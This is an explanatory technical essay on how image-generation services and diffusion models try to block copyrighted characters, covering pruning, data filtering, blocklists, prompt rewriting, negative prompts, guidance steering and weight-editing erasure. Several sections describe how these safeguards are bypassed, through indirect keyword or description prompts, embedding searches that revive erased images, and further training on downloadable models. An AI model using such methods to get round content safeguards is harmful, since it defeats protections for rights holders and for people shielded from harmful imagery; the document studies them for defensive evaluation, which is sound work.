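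Two methods from 2024 rest on the hopeful view. NeMo looks for neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly to the caption of a memorized image, and removes them. Wanda removes individual weights elsewhere in the network. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested both on images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized exactly. Dominik Hintersdorf, one of the paper's three lead authors, had also led the work on NeMo. When prompted with the original captions, the model could reproduce 98% of the images before either method was applied, 20% after NeMo and none after Wanda.

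Instead of using captions, the researchers then searched directly for text embeddings that would make the model reproduce each image, even if no words could produce those embeddings. With these embeddings, the model reproduced 99% of the images after NeMo and 72% after Wanda.

The researchers also ran the same search on images that the model hadn't memorized, because a search long enough to make the model draw anything would prove nothing about what the model had stored. The search recovered almost none of these images, and forcing an arbitrary image out of the model took more than ten times as many steps.

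The researchers also found no single place where an image was stored. They searched for an embedding that would reproduce one memorized image, starting from 100 random points, and every search succeeded. Different embeddings for the same image activated the network differently, and the pruning methods selected different weights for each embedding. Wanda could remove the images permanently if it cut 10% of the weights instead of 1%, but this badly damaged the quality of the other images the model generated.

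Retraining the whole network worked better. The researchers repeatedly searched for embeddings that brought an image back, then trained the model to respond to them with a similar but not identical image. Afterwards, the search recovered only 2% of the images, and general image quality didn't suffer. The same training failed when they confined it to a LoRA.

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) also proposes pruning, but its aim is to leave the network less capacity for memorizing individual images, so it doesn't need to find where any particular image is stored. The method removes the attention heads that contribute least when little noise remains, then trains the network further. It seems unlikely to help much with Elsa, because a network with less capacity should rely more on patterns that recur across many pictures, and she is one of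 those patterns.

All of this work concerns single images, so it applies only indirectly to erasing a character. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing one picture of a car differs from stopping a model from drawing cars. They tried two methods meant for erasing whole concepts, and the search still recovered 98% and 97% of the memorized images. This doesn't show that the methods fail at erasing concepts, but the suspected cause is worrying for characters too: the methods train against one prompt or slight variations of it. Elsa appears in far more pictures than any one poster, under many more descriptions, and her design overlaps with things the model needs for other purposes, such as braids and snow. If single images are spread through the weights, her design very likely is too.

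This matters more when people have the model's weights. Anyone can run this kind of search on a downloadable model. Users of a hosted service type words and can't feed in arbitrary embeddings, so breaking the link between the words and the picture may be good enough there.

### Taking the character out of the training data

A developer could avoid having to erase a character by leaving it out of the training data. Researchers often call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning, but finding all of that data is difficult. Elsa, for example, appears in fan art, on backpacks and birthday cakes, and in the background of family photographs whose captions don't mention her.

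Searching captions for names misses many relevant images. Verma and colleagues at first counted 172 training images of the actress Thandiwe Newton, then found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". Spider-Man has at least as many spellings and also goes by Peter Parker. Name searches also catch unrelated images, so using a simple search for "mario" to filter the data would remove images of marionettes.

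A model may learn less about a character from images whose captions leave out the name. According to *TACO*, specific captions strengthen the link between an image and the words that retrieve it, so a photo of an Elsa backpack captioned "first day of school" should do little to teach a model the word "Elsa". Verma and colleagues also found that models learned some people poorly when nearly all their photographs showed other people too, which suggests that models learn less from background appearances. But a model can still learn the design from such pictures and associate it with other words, and an indirect prompt might then produce the character. CommonCanvas, for example, learned to draw Mickey Mouse from personal photographs.

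An image classifier can find pictures that captions miss. The most thorough test of this approach is a child safety paper, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 20 automated ways of finding every picture of a child in a training set. The best found 93.9%, which would still leave millions in a web-scale dataset. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children, so a developer who used it would discard a lot of harmless data.

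A miss rate of 6.1% is a serious problem for anything popular. Verma and colleagues counted about 213,000 training images with Van Gogh's style. A filter that missed 6.1% of them would leave about 13,000, and the lowest threshold for learning a style was 112. To get below that threshold, the filter would have to catch about 99.95% of the images. A character detector might do better than a child detector because a character has a fixed design. It might also do worse, because it has to recognize plush toys, costumes and charcoal sketches too. Either way, filtering is most likely to work for obscure characters, whose owners have the least reason to worry.

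Stricter filters can work, but they make the model less useful. Creţu and colleagues describe developers who removed all pictures of people from an earlier model's training data and then couldn't get it to draw people at all. A model trained without cartoons would probably struggle to draw Elsa too, but few people would want it. Even the narrower filter for children made it harder to get pictures of playgrounds and young women.

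Since the harm comes from combining a character with a harmful setting, a developer could instead filter out the setting and keep the characters. Models can combine concepts they have only seen separately, so the filter has to remove at least one of the two thoroughly. Thorough removal is hard for settings too. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed training images that a classifier scored as likely sexual, but other researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures.

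A large company could afford to check the images. Creţu and colleagues needed eight high-end graphics processors for nine days to label 34 million images. At that rate, a dataset of 2.3 billion would take roughly 4,800 processor-days. Retraining costs more. Verma and colleagues estimated that measuring the threshold for one concept by retraining, with up to 100,000 images of it, would cost about $10 million. If each run halves the range still to be searched, that estimate covers about 17 runs at roughly $600,000 each. Those figures are for models of Stable Diffusion's generation.

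A developer could filter the training data and retrain the model once, handling many owners' requests in the same run. But new films introduce new characters, and missing a batch of fan art may mean starting over. *ActErase* (2026) warns that unwanted concepts can still appear in response to seemingly safe prompts, which may require further rounds of retraining. Even a perfect filter can't guarantee that a downloadable model will stay unable to produce a character, because Creţu and colleagues found that users can put a missing concept back by training the model further.

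## Can a service block a character without changing the model?

A company that runs a hosted service can put safeguards around the model instead of retraining it for every new character. The simplest safeguard is a blocklist, in which a program compares each prompt with a list of characters' names and refuses any match. This costs almost nothing to run, and the company can add a name on the day a studio complains.

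But users can ask for a character without using its name. "Elsa" is also an ordinary first name, so a blocklist that refuses it will reject some innocent requests, such as a birthday card for someone named Elsa, while still letting through an indirect prompt such as "videogame, plumber". In tests by He and colleagues, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts that contained characters' names but produced close likenesses of some of the same characters from 60-word descriptions.

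A misspelled name can get past a blocklist, but older image models usually fail to draw the character from it. When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each name, the image model Playground v2.5 drew only 8 of 50 characters. With three letters replaced, it drew one. This result might not hold today, because several newer models use a full language model as their text encoder, which may cope better with typos.

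### How much description does a model need?

He and colleagues studied 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, ranging from Mickey Mouse and Batman to Pikachu and Monkey D. Luffy. They used five image models (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and DALL·E 3) and one video model, VideoFusion. Most of the detailed results come from Playground v2.5, which made the best pictures.

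They measured two things. The first is the number of characters that a judge recognizes:

DETECT = Σ d(C, I)

Here I is the picture made for character C, and d is 1 if the judge finds the character in it and 0 if not. The sum runs over all 50 characters, so a lower score means better protection. A service could get a perfect score by returning a gray square every time, so the second measure checks whether users still get roughly what they asked for:

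CONS = (1/50) · Σ P("yes" | I, "Does this figure show s(C)?")

In this formula, s(C) is a general description of the character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and P is the probability that a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures) answers yes. A score of about 0.75 is good. Prompts with three wrong letters in the name scored about 0.33. The measure covers only the figure, so it doesn't show whether the image kept the rest of the scene.

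The judge was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. On 200 sample pictures, it agreed with the majority of six human raters, all of them authors of the paper, 82.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 80% on another 50 characters but, oddly, only 69% when the question named the character to look for. An error rate of roughly one in six is low enough to distinguish a count of 30 characters from a count of 14, but differences of two or three characters don't mean much.

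Prompts that named the character produced about 60% of the characters. Descriptions of about 60 words, which GPT-4 wrote without using the names, produced about 48%, so leaving out the name reduced the share surprisingly little.

The researchers then looked for the shortest prompts that work. They used GPT-4 to generate 50 keywords for each character and ranked these in several ways, such as by how close each keyword's text embedding was to the name's, or by how often the keyword appeared alongside the name in large collections of text. The most effective ranking used the captions of LAION, a huge set of web images used to train many image models. Its top five keywords did almost as well as a 60-word description, and its top 20 did better, probably because the model learned the same associations from the captions during training.

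This makes refusals imprecise. Someone who types "videogame, plumber" may want Mario or may just want a plumber, and the service has no good evidence of which. If it refuses the request, it will annoy people who only wanted a plumber.

### Rewriting the prompt

Instead of refusing a request, a service can have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3. He and colleagues simulated the process with GPT-4, using instructions that people had extracted from DALL·E 3. These may not be the exact instructions, but the researchers checked that DALL·E 3 did not change their rewritten prompts. The instructions told GPT-4 to describe a different character, with a specific change such as another color or hairstyle.

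On Playground v2.5, rewriting prompts cut the number of detected characters from 30 to 14. The researchers' own example suggests why it didn't do better. GPT-4 rewrote "Mario" as a description of a man of Italian descent with a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls, which replaced the name with an indirect prompt for the same character. Rewrites that failed also contained more of the top LAION keywords than those that worked, an average of 0.67 compared with 0.39.

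Developers can combine rewriting with a negative prompt n, which takes the place of the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance:

ε̃ = ε(z, c) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

As before, z is the noisy latent, c is the embedding of the user's prompt and w is the guidance strength. The program exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from the negative prompt, n. If n is "red hat", the picture moves away from red hats.

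The table gives the number of characters, out of 50, that the judge detected in Playground v2.5's pictures, averaged over three runs and rounded.

| Negative prompt | Prompt is the character's name | Prompt is rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30 | 17 |
| The character's name | 24 | 8 |
| The name and ten keywords | 21 | 4 |

The phrase "copyrighted character" did not help, presumably because copyrighted characters have no common look for the model to avoid. The character's own name worked much better, but mainly on rewritten prompts. If the user types "Elsa" and the negative prompt is also "Elsa", the two predictions in the formula's brackets are identical and cancel out. This leaves ε(z, c), which is still a prediction for "Elsa", just without the extra guidance. After rewriting, the two texts differ, so the predictions no longer cancel and the negative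 prompt can steer the image away from Elsa.

The full combination also worked on other image models. Detected characters fell from 33 to 2 on Stable Diffusion XL, from 34 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF, and from 25 to 5 on PixArt-α. Consistency with the user's request stayed level or rose slightly. On the video model VideoFusion, the number fell only from 28 to 11. The researchers checked only three frames of each 16-frame clip, so they could have missed a character who appeared briefly between them.

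### Knowing which character to block

These figures depend on the service knowing which character a request will produce, so that it can put the name, such as "Mario", in the negative prompt. He and colleagues supplied the right name every time, but a real service would have to work it out from prompts such as "videogame, plumber".

In a feasibility test, a language model judged which prompts resembled a copyrighted character from a mix of 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts. It caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. A second method, which compared each prompt with a database of descriptions, did slightly worse.

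Those rates look better in a balanced test than they would in use. Suppose one request in 100 is for a famous character. Out of 10,000 requests, the detector would catch 94 of the 100 character requests and wrongly flag about 330 of the other 9,900, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes. Most of the wrongly flagged users may never notice if a flag only adds a negative prompt, but they will notice a refusal. The test also used descriptions, which give a detector more information than two or three keywords do.

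Even a perfect detector wouldn't be enough by itself. When the researchers added the character's correct name as a negative prompt but didn't rewrite the indirect prompts, the number of detected characters fell from 21 to 10 for descriptions and from 30 to 16 for sets of 50 keywords.

### Telling the image model to be original

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a task in steps, often helps language models. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) tried it on image models in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*. All three work for the reinsurer Munich Re, which has an interest in how often such models create legal liability.

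The researchers added fixed text to the image model's prompt, and no language model does any reasoning in this method. The chain-of-thought version told the model to imagine a new interpretation of the character, add a creative twist and make sure the result was legally distinct. A second version, called task instruction, asked for an original creation with "inventive shapes, different colors, and fantastical clothing". The researchers used the same 50 characters as He and colleagues. People judged the pictures, and the table shows how many characters they considered infringing. Their opinion isn't a legal finding.

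| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 34 | 39 | 33 |
| Name, chain-of-thought | 19 | 40 | 31 |
| Name, task instruction | 3 | 36 | 30 |
| Keywords and negative prompt | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, chain-of-thought | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, task instruction | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The added text by itself worked well only on Stable Diffusion 2, the weakest of the three models. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more, which makes it harder to stop them from drawing a character named in the prompt. The wording may also suit Stable Diffusion 2 in particular, because they chose it from several drafts by comparing results on that model. An image model also can't check whether its picture is "legally distinct". The task instruction probably did better there because it mentions shapes, colors and clothes, which a model can draw.

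The last three rows are more encouraging, though they differ from one another by only a few characters. The negative prompt accounts for most of the effect, but for some characters it made Stable Diffusion 3 return a blank background with nobody in it. This fits the formula, since subtracting the negative prompt "Mario" from the prompt "Generate an image using the character description Mario" leaves little to draw.

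The effectiveness of negative prompts also varies a lot between models. With the character's name in both the prompt and the negative prompt, Stable Diffusion 3 went from 39 infringing characters to 8, but PixArt only went from 33 to 22. He et al. found an even smaller drop on Playground v2.5, from 30 to 24. They used a guidance scale of 3, compared with 7.5 in the Munich Re tests, and a higher scale pushes the image harder both toward the prompt and away from the negative prompt. Developers can't safely assume that a result from one model, or even one setting, will carry over to another.

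### Do current services do better?

Most of the models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024. The best evidence on more recent products comes from Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They work for Sony, whose film studio was among those that complained to ByteDance, so they aren't entirely neutral. In March 2026 they sent 1,809 prompts to 14 image systems: 11 commercial products from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI, and three open-weight models that they ran themselves. The prompts covered 201 subjects, including superheroes, cartoon and video game characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts named the subject, while others only described it.

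The three open-weight models refused no prompts. Among the commercial products, refusals ranged from about 1% of prompts for Stability AI's models to 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused almost every prompt that named a character or celebrity. That pattern looks very much like the result of a blocklist, although the researchers couldn't see what caused any particular refusal.

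Descriptions were much harder to stop than names. On average, the 14 systems refused only 7 to 8% of descriptions. Another 27 to 28% produced something recognizable, compared with about half of the prompts with names. Those averages include celebrities, whom the systems rarely drew well from a description. For superheroes and villains, longer descriptions and keyword lists produced a recognizable character 47 to 48% of the time, close to the 48% that He and colleagues found on a much older model. For cartoon and video game characters, they did so 27 to 28% of the time.

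Some companies did better. Titan refused 66% of the longer descriptions of superheroes and produced recognizable content for 17% of them. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused 37% and produced recognizable content for 29%. A service can therefore catch many indirect prompts, whether by checking the prompt or the finished picture, although most services weren't doing so in early 2026.

These rates are probably a bit too high. The automatic judge was right only 68% of the time on a separate set of images, and it tended to detect famous subjects where there were none. The study also has no ordinary prompts, so it can't show how many harmless requests Titan refuses to get its good results. OpenAI and Google have both released newer image models than the ones tested.

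### Steering away from unwanted content

A negative prompt pushes against the unwanted text everywhere in the picture and at every step. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, designed a more selective version. At each step the program makes three predictions: one with a blank prompt, one with the user's prompt c, and one with a text u that lists unwanted content. It combines them as follows:

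ε̄ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − μ · (ε(z, u) − ε(z))]

Here s is the guidance scale, equal to 1 + w in the earlier notation. If μ is zero, this is ordinary guidance. The program sets μ separately for each number in the prediction. It sets μ to zero where the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the one for the unwanted text by at least a small threshold λ. Elsewhere μ grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1.

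Suppose one number in the model's prediction is 0.4 with a blank prompt and 0.6 with the user's prompt, and that s is 4 and λ is 0.01. Ordinary guidance gives 0.4 + 4 · 0.2 = 1.2. If the prediction for the unwanted text is 0.5, the gap between it and the prediction for the user's prompt is 0.1, which is above the threshold λ, so the result stays at 1.2. If the prediction for the unwanted text is 0.62, it is nearly the same as the prediction for the user's prompt. With a strong safety setting, μ then reaches 1 and the result drops to 0.4 + 4 · (0.2 − 0.22) = 0.32.

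The method can also start a few steps late to preserve the picture's layout. This delay may be a mistake for combinations such as Elsa and a stabbing, because Nie and colleagues found that the early, noisy steps largely determine how concepts combine.

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, act mainly on the text embedding. They collect the embeddings of unwanted phrases as the columns of a matrix C. These columns span a subspace, roughly the region of meaning that the phrases have in common. The matrix

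P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any embedding onto that subspace, so (I − P) keeps only the part that lies outside it (I is the identity matrix). To find the words responsible for unwanted content, the program leaves out each word i in turn, averages the embeddings of the remaining words to get p̄ᵢ, and measures how far that average lies from the subspace:

dᵢ = ‖(I − P) p̄ᵢ‖

If removing a word moves the prompt further from the unwanted region, that word was probably pulling the prompt toward it. The program flags a word if the prompt's distance from the region without that word is more than 1% above the average distance when each of the other words is removed. It then removes the unwanted part of the flagged word's embedding, while keeping the result within the range of meanings in the rest of the prompt. Deleting the whole word could muddle the prompt and make the picture worse.

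Because the method compares embeddings, in principle it could catch a phrase whose embedding is close to that of "Elsa", even if the phrase doesn't contain her name. But Yoon and colleagues designed it for unsafe content and artists' styles, not for characters.

On current models the results are mixed. In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tested SAFREE and their own refined version of it on five recent open-weight models. Their version replaces the yes-or-no decision about each word with a sliding scale, so that a borderline word is only partly changed. Depending on the model, it turned between 30% and 68% of unsafe pictures into safe ones, compared with 21% to 58% for SAFREE. Both methods steer the text embedding, and even the best result left about a third of the unsafe pictures unsafe. These figures pool pornography, gore and five protected characters, so they don't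 measure how well either method removes characters in particular.

### Swapping in a lookalike that isn't one

All these methods push a picture away from something without specifying what should appear instead. In *Erase but Preserve*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the model a replacement. No ordinary word is an obvious substitute for Donald Duck, so they learn an embedding for a figure with roughly his outline but none of his distinctive details.

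The learning process minimizes a weighted sum of two errors, α · L_S + β · L_D. The first error concerns the outline. The program starts a picture from the character's name and stops at an early, noisy stage, when only the rough layout exists. From that point it predicts the finished picture twice, once with the character's name and once with the new embedding. It blurs both predictions, which leaves only the large shapes, and compares them:

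L_S = average of ‖blur(x_name) − blur(x_new)‖²

The second error concerns the details. The program takes a clean reference picture of the character and adds a moderate amount of noise ε, enough to hide fine detail but not the overall shape. Ordinary training would reward the model for predicting that noise well. Here the sign is reversed:

L_D = −average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, new)‖²

Minimizing L_D makes the new embedding as bad as possible at restoring the character's details. This changes only the embedding and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

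When a user's prompt contains a listed name, the program swaps in the new embedding for that name. It also blends some of the replacement into the markers that end and pad the text, because these carry traces of the character. Without this blending, the detection rate (the share of pictures in which a judge still recognizes the character) was 12.7% instead of 6.0%. The model uses the original prompt until the picture's layout settles, which in one example took a little over a quarter of the process, and the program then makes the swap. Swapping from the first step lowered the detection rate to 3.0% but changed the rest of the picture much more.

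The researchers tested 80 animated characters in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 100 pictures of each. They used two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-3, as judges. A similarity score of 1 means a picture is identical to the original.

| Method | Detection rate, LLaVA-1.5 | Detection rate, BLIP-3 | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 66.9% | 64.7% | 1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | 20.0% | 18.2% | 0.286 |
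| SAFREE | 12.8% | 11.9% | 0.213 |
| Negative prompt | 11.1% | 11.5% | 0.384 |
| Replacement embedding | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.467 |

The replacement did better than every other method on both measures, including two methods that the table leaves out. It also worked on newer models. LLaVA-1.5 still recognized the character in 5.6% of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 7.9% from Z-Image. On ordinary prompts, the score for how well the picture matches the text fell from 0.326 to 0.312, which is puzzling because a method that acts only on listed names should leave such prompts untouched.

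The embedding can also be mixed with the original in any proportion:

e = e_new + a · (e_character − e_new)

The character disappears at a = 0 and comes back completely at a = 1. A company could in theory choose a value of a for each character. Researchers can also use the learned embedding as the replacement concept when they permanently edit a model's weights. This lowered detection for three of the four editing methods that Li and colleagues tried.

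The method's main weakness is that it does nothing unless the prompt contains a listed term. A request for an ice queen with a younger sister and a talking snowman would reach the model unchanged, and Li and colleagues report no test on such descriptions. A company could add descriptive phrases to the list, but then everyone who typed "videogame plumber" would get a non-Mario, and there are far more ways to describe a character than to name one. The figures of 6.0% and 4.0% therefore apply to users who type the name. A service could run a detector like the one He and colleagues tried before making the swap, but the detector's mistakes would add to those of the replacement.

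### Has anyone tested this on harmful scenes?

Studies by He et al., Sarna et al. and Li et al. measured whether the character appears, not what it is doing. Hoag et al. checked that their prompts contained nothing overtly explicit. Safe Latent Diffusion's standard list of unwanted content, by contrast, runs from hate and violence to theft and vandalism but includes no characters.

Removing a character and removing a harmful context can require opposite settings. If the prompt is "Elsa stabs a man" and the negative prompt is "Elsa", the formula exaggerates the difference between them, which is the stabbing. Elsa may disappear, which may satisfy her owner, but the image will still show a stabbing. If the negative prompt is "stabbing, blood" instead, Elsa should stay and the violence should fade. That is closer to what an owner who licenses Elsa for birthday cards would want, and Safe Latent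 Diffusion's standard list already works this way. It may well work with Elsa too, since the method doesn't depend on who is in the picture, but somebody would have to test it.

Li and colleagues' replacement has a similar but worse problem, because they designed it to preserve the rest of the scene. A successful swap would show somebody with Elsa's outline standing over the man. The judges might not recognize her, but a viewer who knows the films might, from the slim figure, the long braid and the ice around her.

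The system in *InGuard* comes closest to handling both halves. It rates every prompt separately for pornography, gore and five protected characters, including Elsa. If the pornography or gore rating is high enough, the system blocks the prompt, whoever is in it. If the only problem is a protected character, it steers the text embedding away from that character and still makes the picture. A further check halfway through generation stops pictures that still look unsafe. Across the five models, 97.9 to 98.8% of requests ended safely (counting blocked requests as safe), and the system blocked or visibly altered 2.6 to 4.5% of harmless ones.

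The prompt ratings were accurate enough to suggest that a rule about combinations is feasible. They caught at least 99% of the risky requests for protected characters and 89 to 98% of the gory ones. If the two ratings' errors were independent, a rule that required both to flag a prompt would catch roughly 89 to 97% of gory requests with a protected character. But the researchers made all the requests for protected characters by inserting the characters' names into ordinary, harmless scenes. The system can also steer away from only one protected character per prompt, so a request for Elsa fighting SpongeBob could defeat it.

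The scoring doesn't treat the combination of a recognizable character and harmful content as a separate harm either. Any image of a recognizable Elsa counts as unsafe, even if she is only holding a birthday cake, while violence without visible blood counts as safe. If the system replaced Elsa with an anonymous blonde woman but still showed her stabbing a man without visible blood, the result would count as a success.

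## How is a character erased from a model's weights?

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen character. Steering doesn't change the weights, so people who run a downloaded copy can leave it out. Some erasure methods train the model to move its output away from the character, while others train it to draw something else instead. A faster approach calculates the new weights directly, without training.

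### Training the model away from the character

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which needs only the name of a concept and no pictures of it. The aim is to make an image less likely the more clearly it shows the concept:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here x is an image, c is the concept, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P_old(x) is the original model's probability of producing the image, and P_old(c | x) is the probability, implied by the same model, that the image shows the concept. η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model was equally likely to produce two images, one with a 90% probability of showing Elsa and the other with a 1% probability. With η = 1, the edited model should produce the second image 90 times as often as the first.

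A diffusion model predicts noise, not the probabilities of whole images, so the researchers turn this aim into a target for the noise predictions:

target = ε*(z) − η · [ε*(z, c) − ε*(z)]

The star marks a frozen copy of the original model, z is the noisy latent, c is now the text embedding of "Elsa", and ε*(z) is the prediction with a blank prompt. The part in brackets is the change that her name makes to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates that change, and ESD reverses it.

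In each training step, a second copy of the model, with weights θ, makes a partly finished picture of Elsa. The frozen copy makes its two predictions for that picture, and the program adjusts θ to shrink ‖ε_θ(z, c) − target‖². Training ran for 1,000 steps.

If one number in the prediction is 0.4 with a blank prompt and 0.6 with "Elsa", the target at η = 1 is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Guidance then widens the gap between the original and edited models. At a guidance strength of 3, the original model's number becomes 1.2 and the edited model's becomes 0.2 + 3 · (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.4, assuming that training hasn't changed the edited model's prediction for a blank prompt.

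The effect of the erasure depends on which weights the program may change. Changing only the cross-attention weights, which connect the prompt to the picture, works mainly when the name appears in the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend this for artists' styles. For nudity and objects, they recommend changing the other weights instead, which affects the visual concept whatever the prompt says.

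Neither kind of edit works very well for a character. After an edit to the cross-attention weights, the prompt "videogame, plumber" may still produce Mario. Editing the other weights is more likely to prevent this, but it may also degrade images of other men with mustaches. When the researchers removed Van Gogh's style this way, pictures in other artists' styles also became somewhat less distinctive.

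ESD also trains a model to avoid a concept without specifying what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated. For example, a child who asks for Elsa on ice skates could get an image without a skater.

### Training the model to draw something else

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) start from the question ESD leaves open: "what should be generated instead?" In their method, Concept Ablation, the developer names a replacement concept, which many papers call an "anchor". Their main example replaces Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, with an ordinary cat.

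They had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, and the original model drew 1,000 pictures from them. A program then made a second version of each prompt, with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". Training shrinks the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions:

loss = w_t · ‖ε_θ(z, r) − ε_θ(z, c)‖

In this formula, z is a cat picture with noise added, r is the embedding of the prompt with "cat", c is the embedding of the same prompt with "Grumpy Cat", and w_t is a weight that depends on the step t. The program holds the prediction for "cat" fixed, so training moves the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" toward it. The program also keeps training the model on ordinary cat pictures, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise damage "cat" too.

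This took about five minutes per concept. The tests included two film characters, R2-D2 and Nemo. After the researchers erased R2-D2, the model still drew BB-8, a similar robot from the same films, fairly faithfully. A cruder method, which trains the model to do badly on pictures of R2-D2, changed BB-8 more. The researchers also tried training the model on pictures of ordinary cats labeled "Grumpy Cat", but for R2-D2 and Nemo, this approach worked less well than matching the predictions.

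### Choosing the replacement

Kumari and colleagues say a replacement should be either a broader category or something similar to the original. "Cat" is an easy replacement for Grumpy Cat because it is a broader category, it keeps the fur and whiskers that most requests need, and no one owns the rights to an ordinary cat.

Elsa has no such obvious category. Replacing her with "woman" loses the gown, the magic and the fairy-tale setting, so a child's picture of a snow queen's castle might contain a woman in everyday clothes. "Young queen with a long blonde braid and ice powers" keeps those details, but it is an indirect prompt for Elsa. Mickey Mouse is even harder to replace, because a model asked for a "cartoon mouse" may well draw Mickey.

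Kumari and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried to erase memorized images. They had ChatGPT write replacement prompts with similar content, but many of these still produced the memorized image, so they generated more prompts and tested them. They added the three that produced the image most often to the list of things to erase, and used the ten that produced it least often as replacements. A developer could do the same for Mickey by checking which descriptions of a mouse produce him.

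*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats choosing a replacement concept as a search. It models concepts as a network whose links measure how much erasing one concept affects another, and finds that erasure strongly affects only closely related concepts. The best replacement is the concept that the erasure affects most, excluding synonyms. The method then learns a blend of several concepts, which can fit better than any single word.

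That rule is designed to protect the rest of the model, and it selects a replacement regardless of who owns it. For Elsa, the most affected concept that isn't a synonym may be her sister Anna, who also belongs to Disney. For Donald Duck, Li and colleagues built a learned figure with his outline but none of his distinctive details. This approach looks more promising for characters because it doesn't depend on finding a replacement word.

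As with steering, even a good replacement leaves the harmful context in place. If "Elsa" becomes "princess", the princess still stabs the man.

### Calculating the new weights directly

Training takes minutes or hours for each character. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces this training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. In cross-attention, one matrix turns each word's embedding into a key and another turns it into a value. The method edits both matrices in the same way, so it can be explained with a single matrix, W.

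The developer makes two lists. E contains the embeddings c to erase, each with a replacement r, and P contains the embeddings p to preserve. The new matrix W should give each erased embedding the output v = W_old · r, which is what the old matrix W_old gave for the replacement. It should leave the outputs for the preserved embeddings alone. The method therefore looks for the W that minimizes

Σ_E ‖W c − v‖² + Σ_P ‖W p − W_old p‖²

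where the first sum runs over the erased embeddings and the second over the preserved ones. This is a least-squares problem, the kind that fits a line to points, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E v cᵀ + Σ_P W_old p pᵀ) · (Σ_E c cᵀ + Σ_P p pᵀ)⁻¹

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so a product such as v cᵀ is a matrix. The superscript ⁻¹ means the inverse of a matrix.

A toy example with two numbers per embedding shows what the formula does. Let "Elsa" be (1, 0) and "princess" be (0, 1), and let the old matrix be the identity, which returns every embedding unchanged. The developer wants a new matrix that maps "Elsa" to "princess" and leaves "princess" unchanged.

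The first bracket is then a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The second bracket is the identity, which is its own inverse, so W equals the first bracket. W sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, as intended.

The embedding (0.8, 0.6) appears on neither list. It is close to "Elsa" but also partly like "princess". The new matrix sends it to (0, 0.8 + 0.6) = (0, 1.4), which removes its Elsa component and increases its princess component from 0.6 to 1.4.

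If (0.8, 0.6) stands for "the snow queen from Frozen", the edit has usefully covered a related prompt that nobody listed, but if it stands for Anna, the edit has damaged a character that the developer may have had a license to keep. The formula treats both cases the same because it uses only the position of the embedding. Real erasures also affect things that often appear with the target. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) found that models often lose the ability to draw stars when developers erase Van Gogh.

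Adding Anna to the list of things to preserve protects her only partly, and it weakens the erasure of Elsa. In the toy example, the formula then has three constraints but only two dimensions, so it can't satisfy them all exactly. The new matrix has rows (0.32, 0.24) and (0.68, 0.76). It sends "Elsa" to (0.32, 0.68), which restores about a third of her, and Anna to (0.4, 1.0), which is still some way from where she started. "Princess" also moves, to (0.24, 0.76).

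Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the formula can usually satisfy a short list exactly, but long lists are harder. Gandikota and colleagues used Unified Concept Editing to erase some artists from a list of 1,000 and preserve the rest. Image quality held up with 100 artists erased but collapsed with 500.

The calculation also fails if the matrix in the second bracket has no inverse. In the toy example, this happens when a developer lists only "Elsa" and preserves nothing, which gives the matrix rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version of the objective with a third term that guarantees an inverse.

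Later methods combine this calculation with training. MACE (2024) trains a small adapter for each concept and then merges the adapters into the model with a similar calculation. It can remove up to 100 concepts, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

### Newer image and video models

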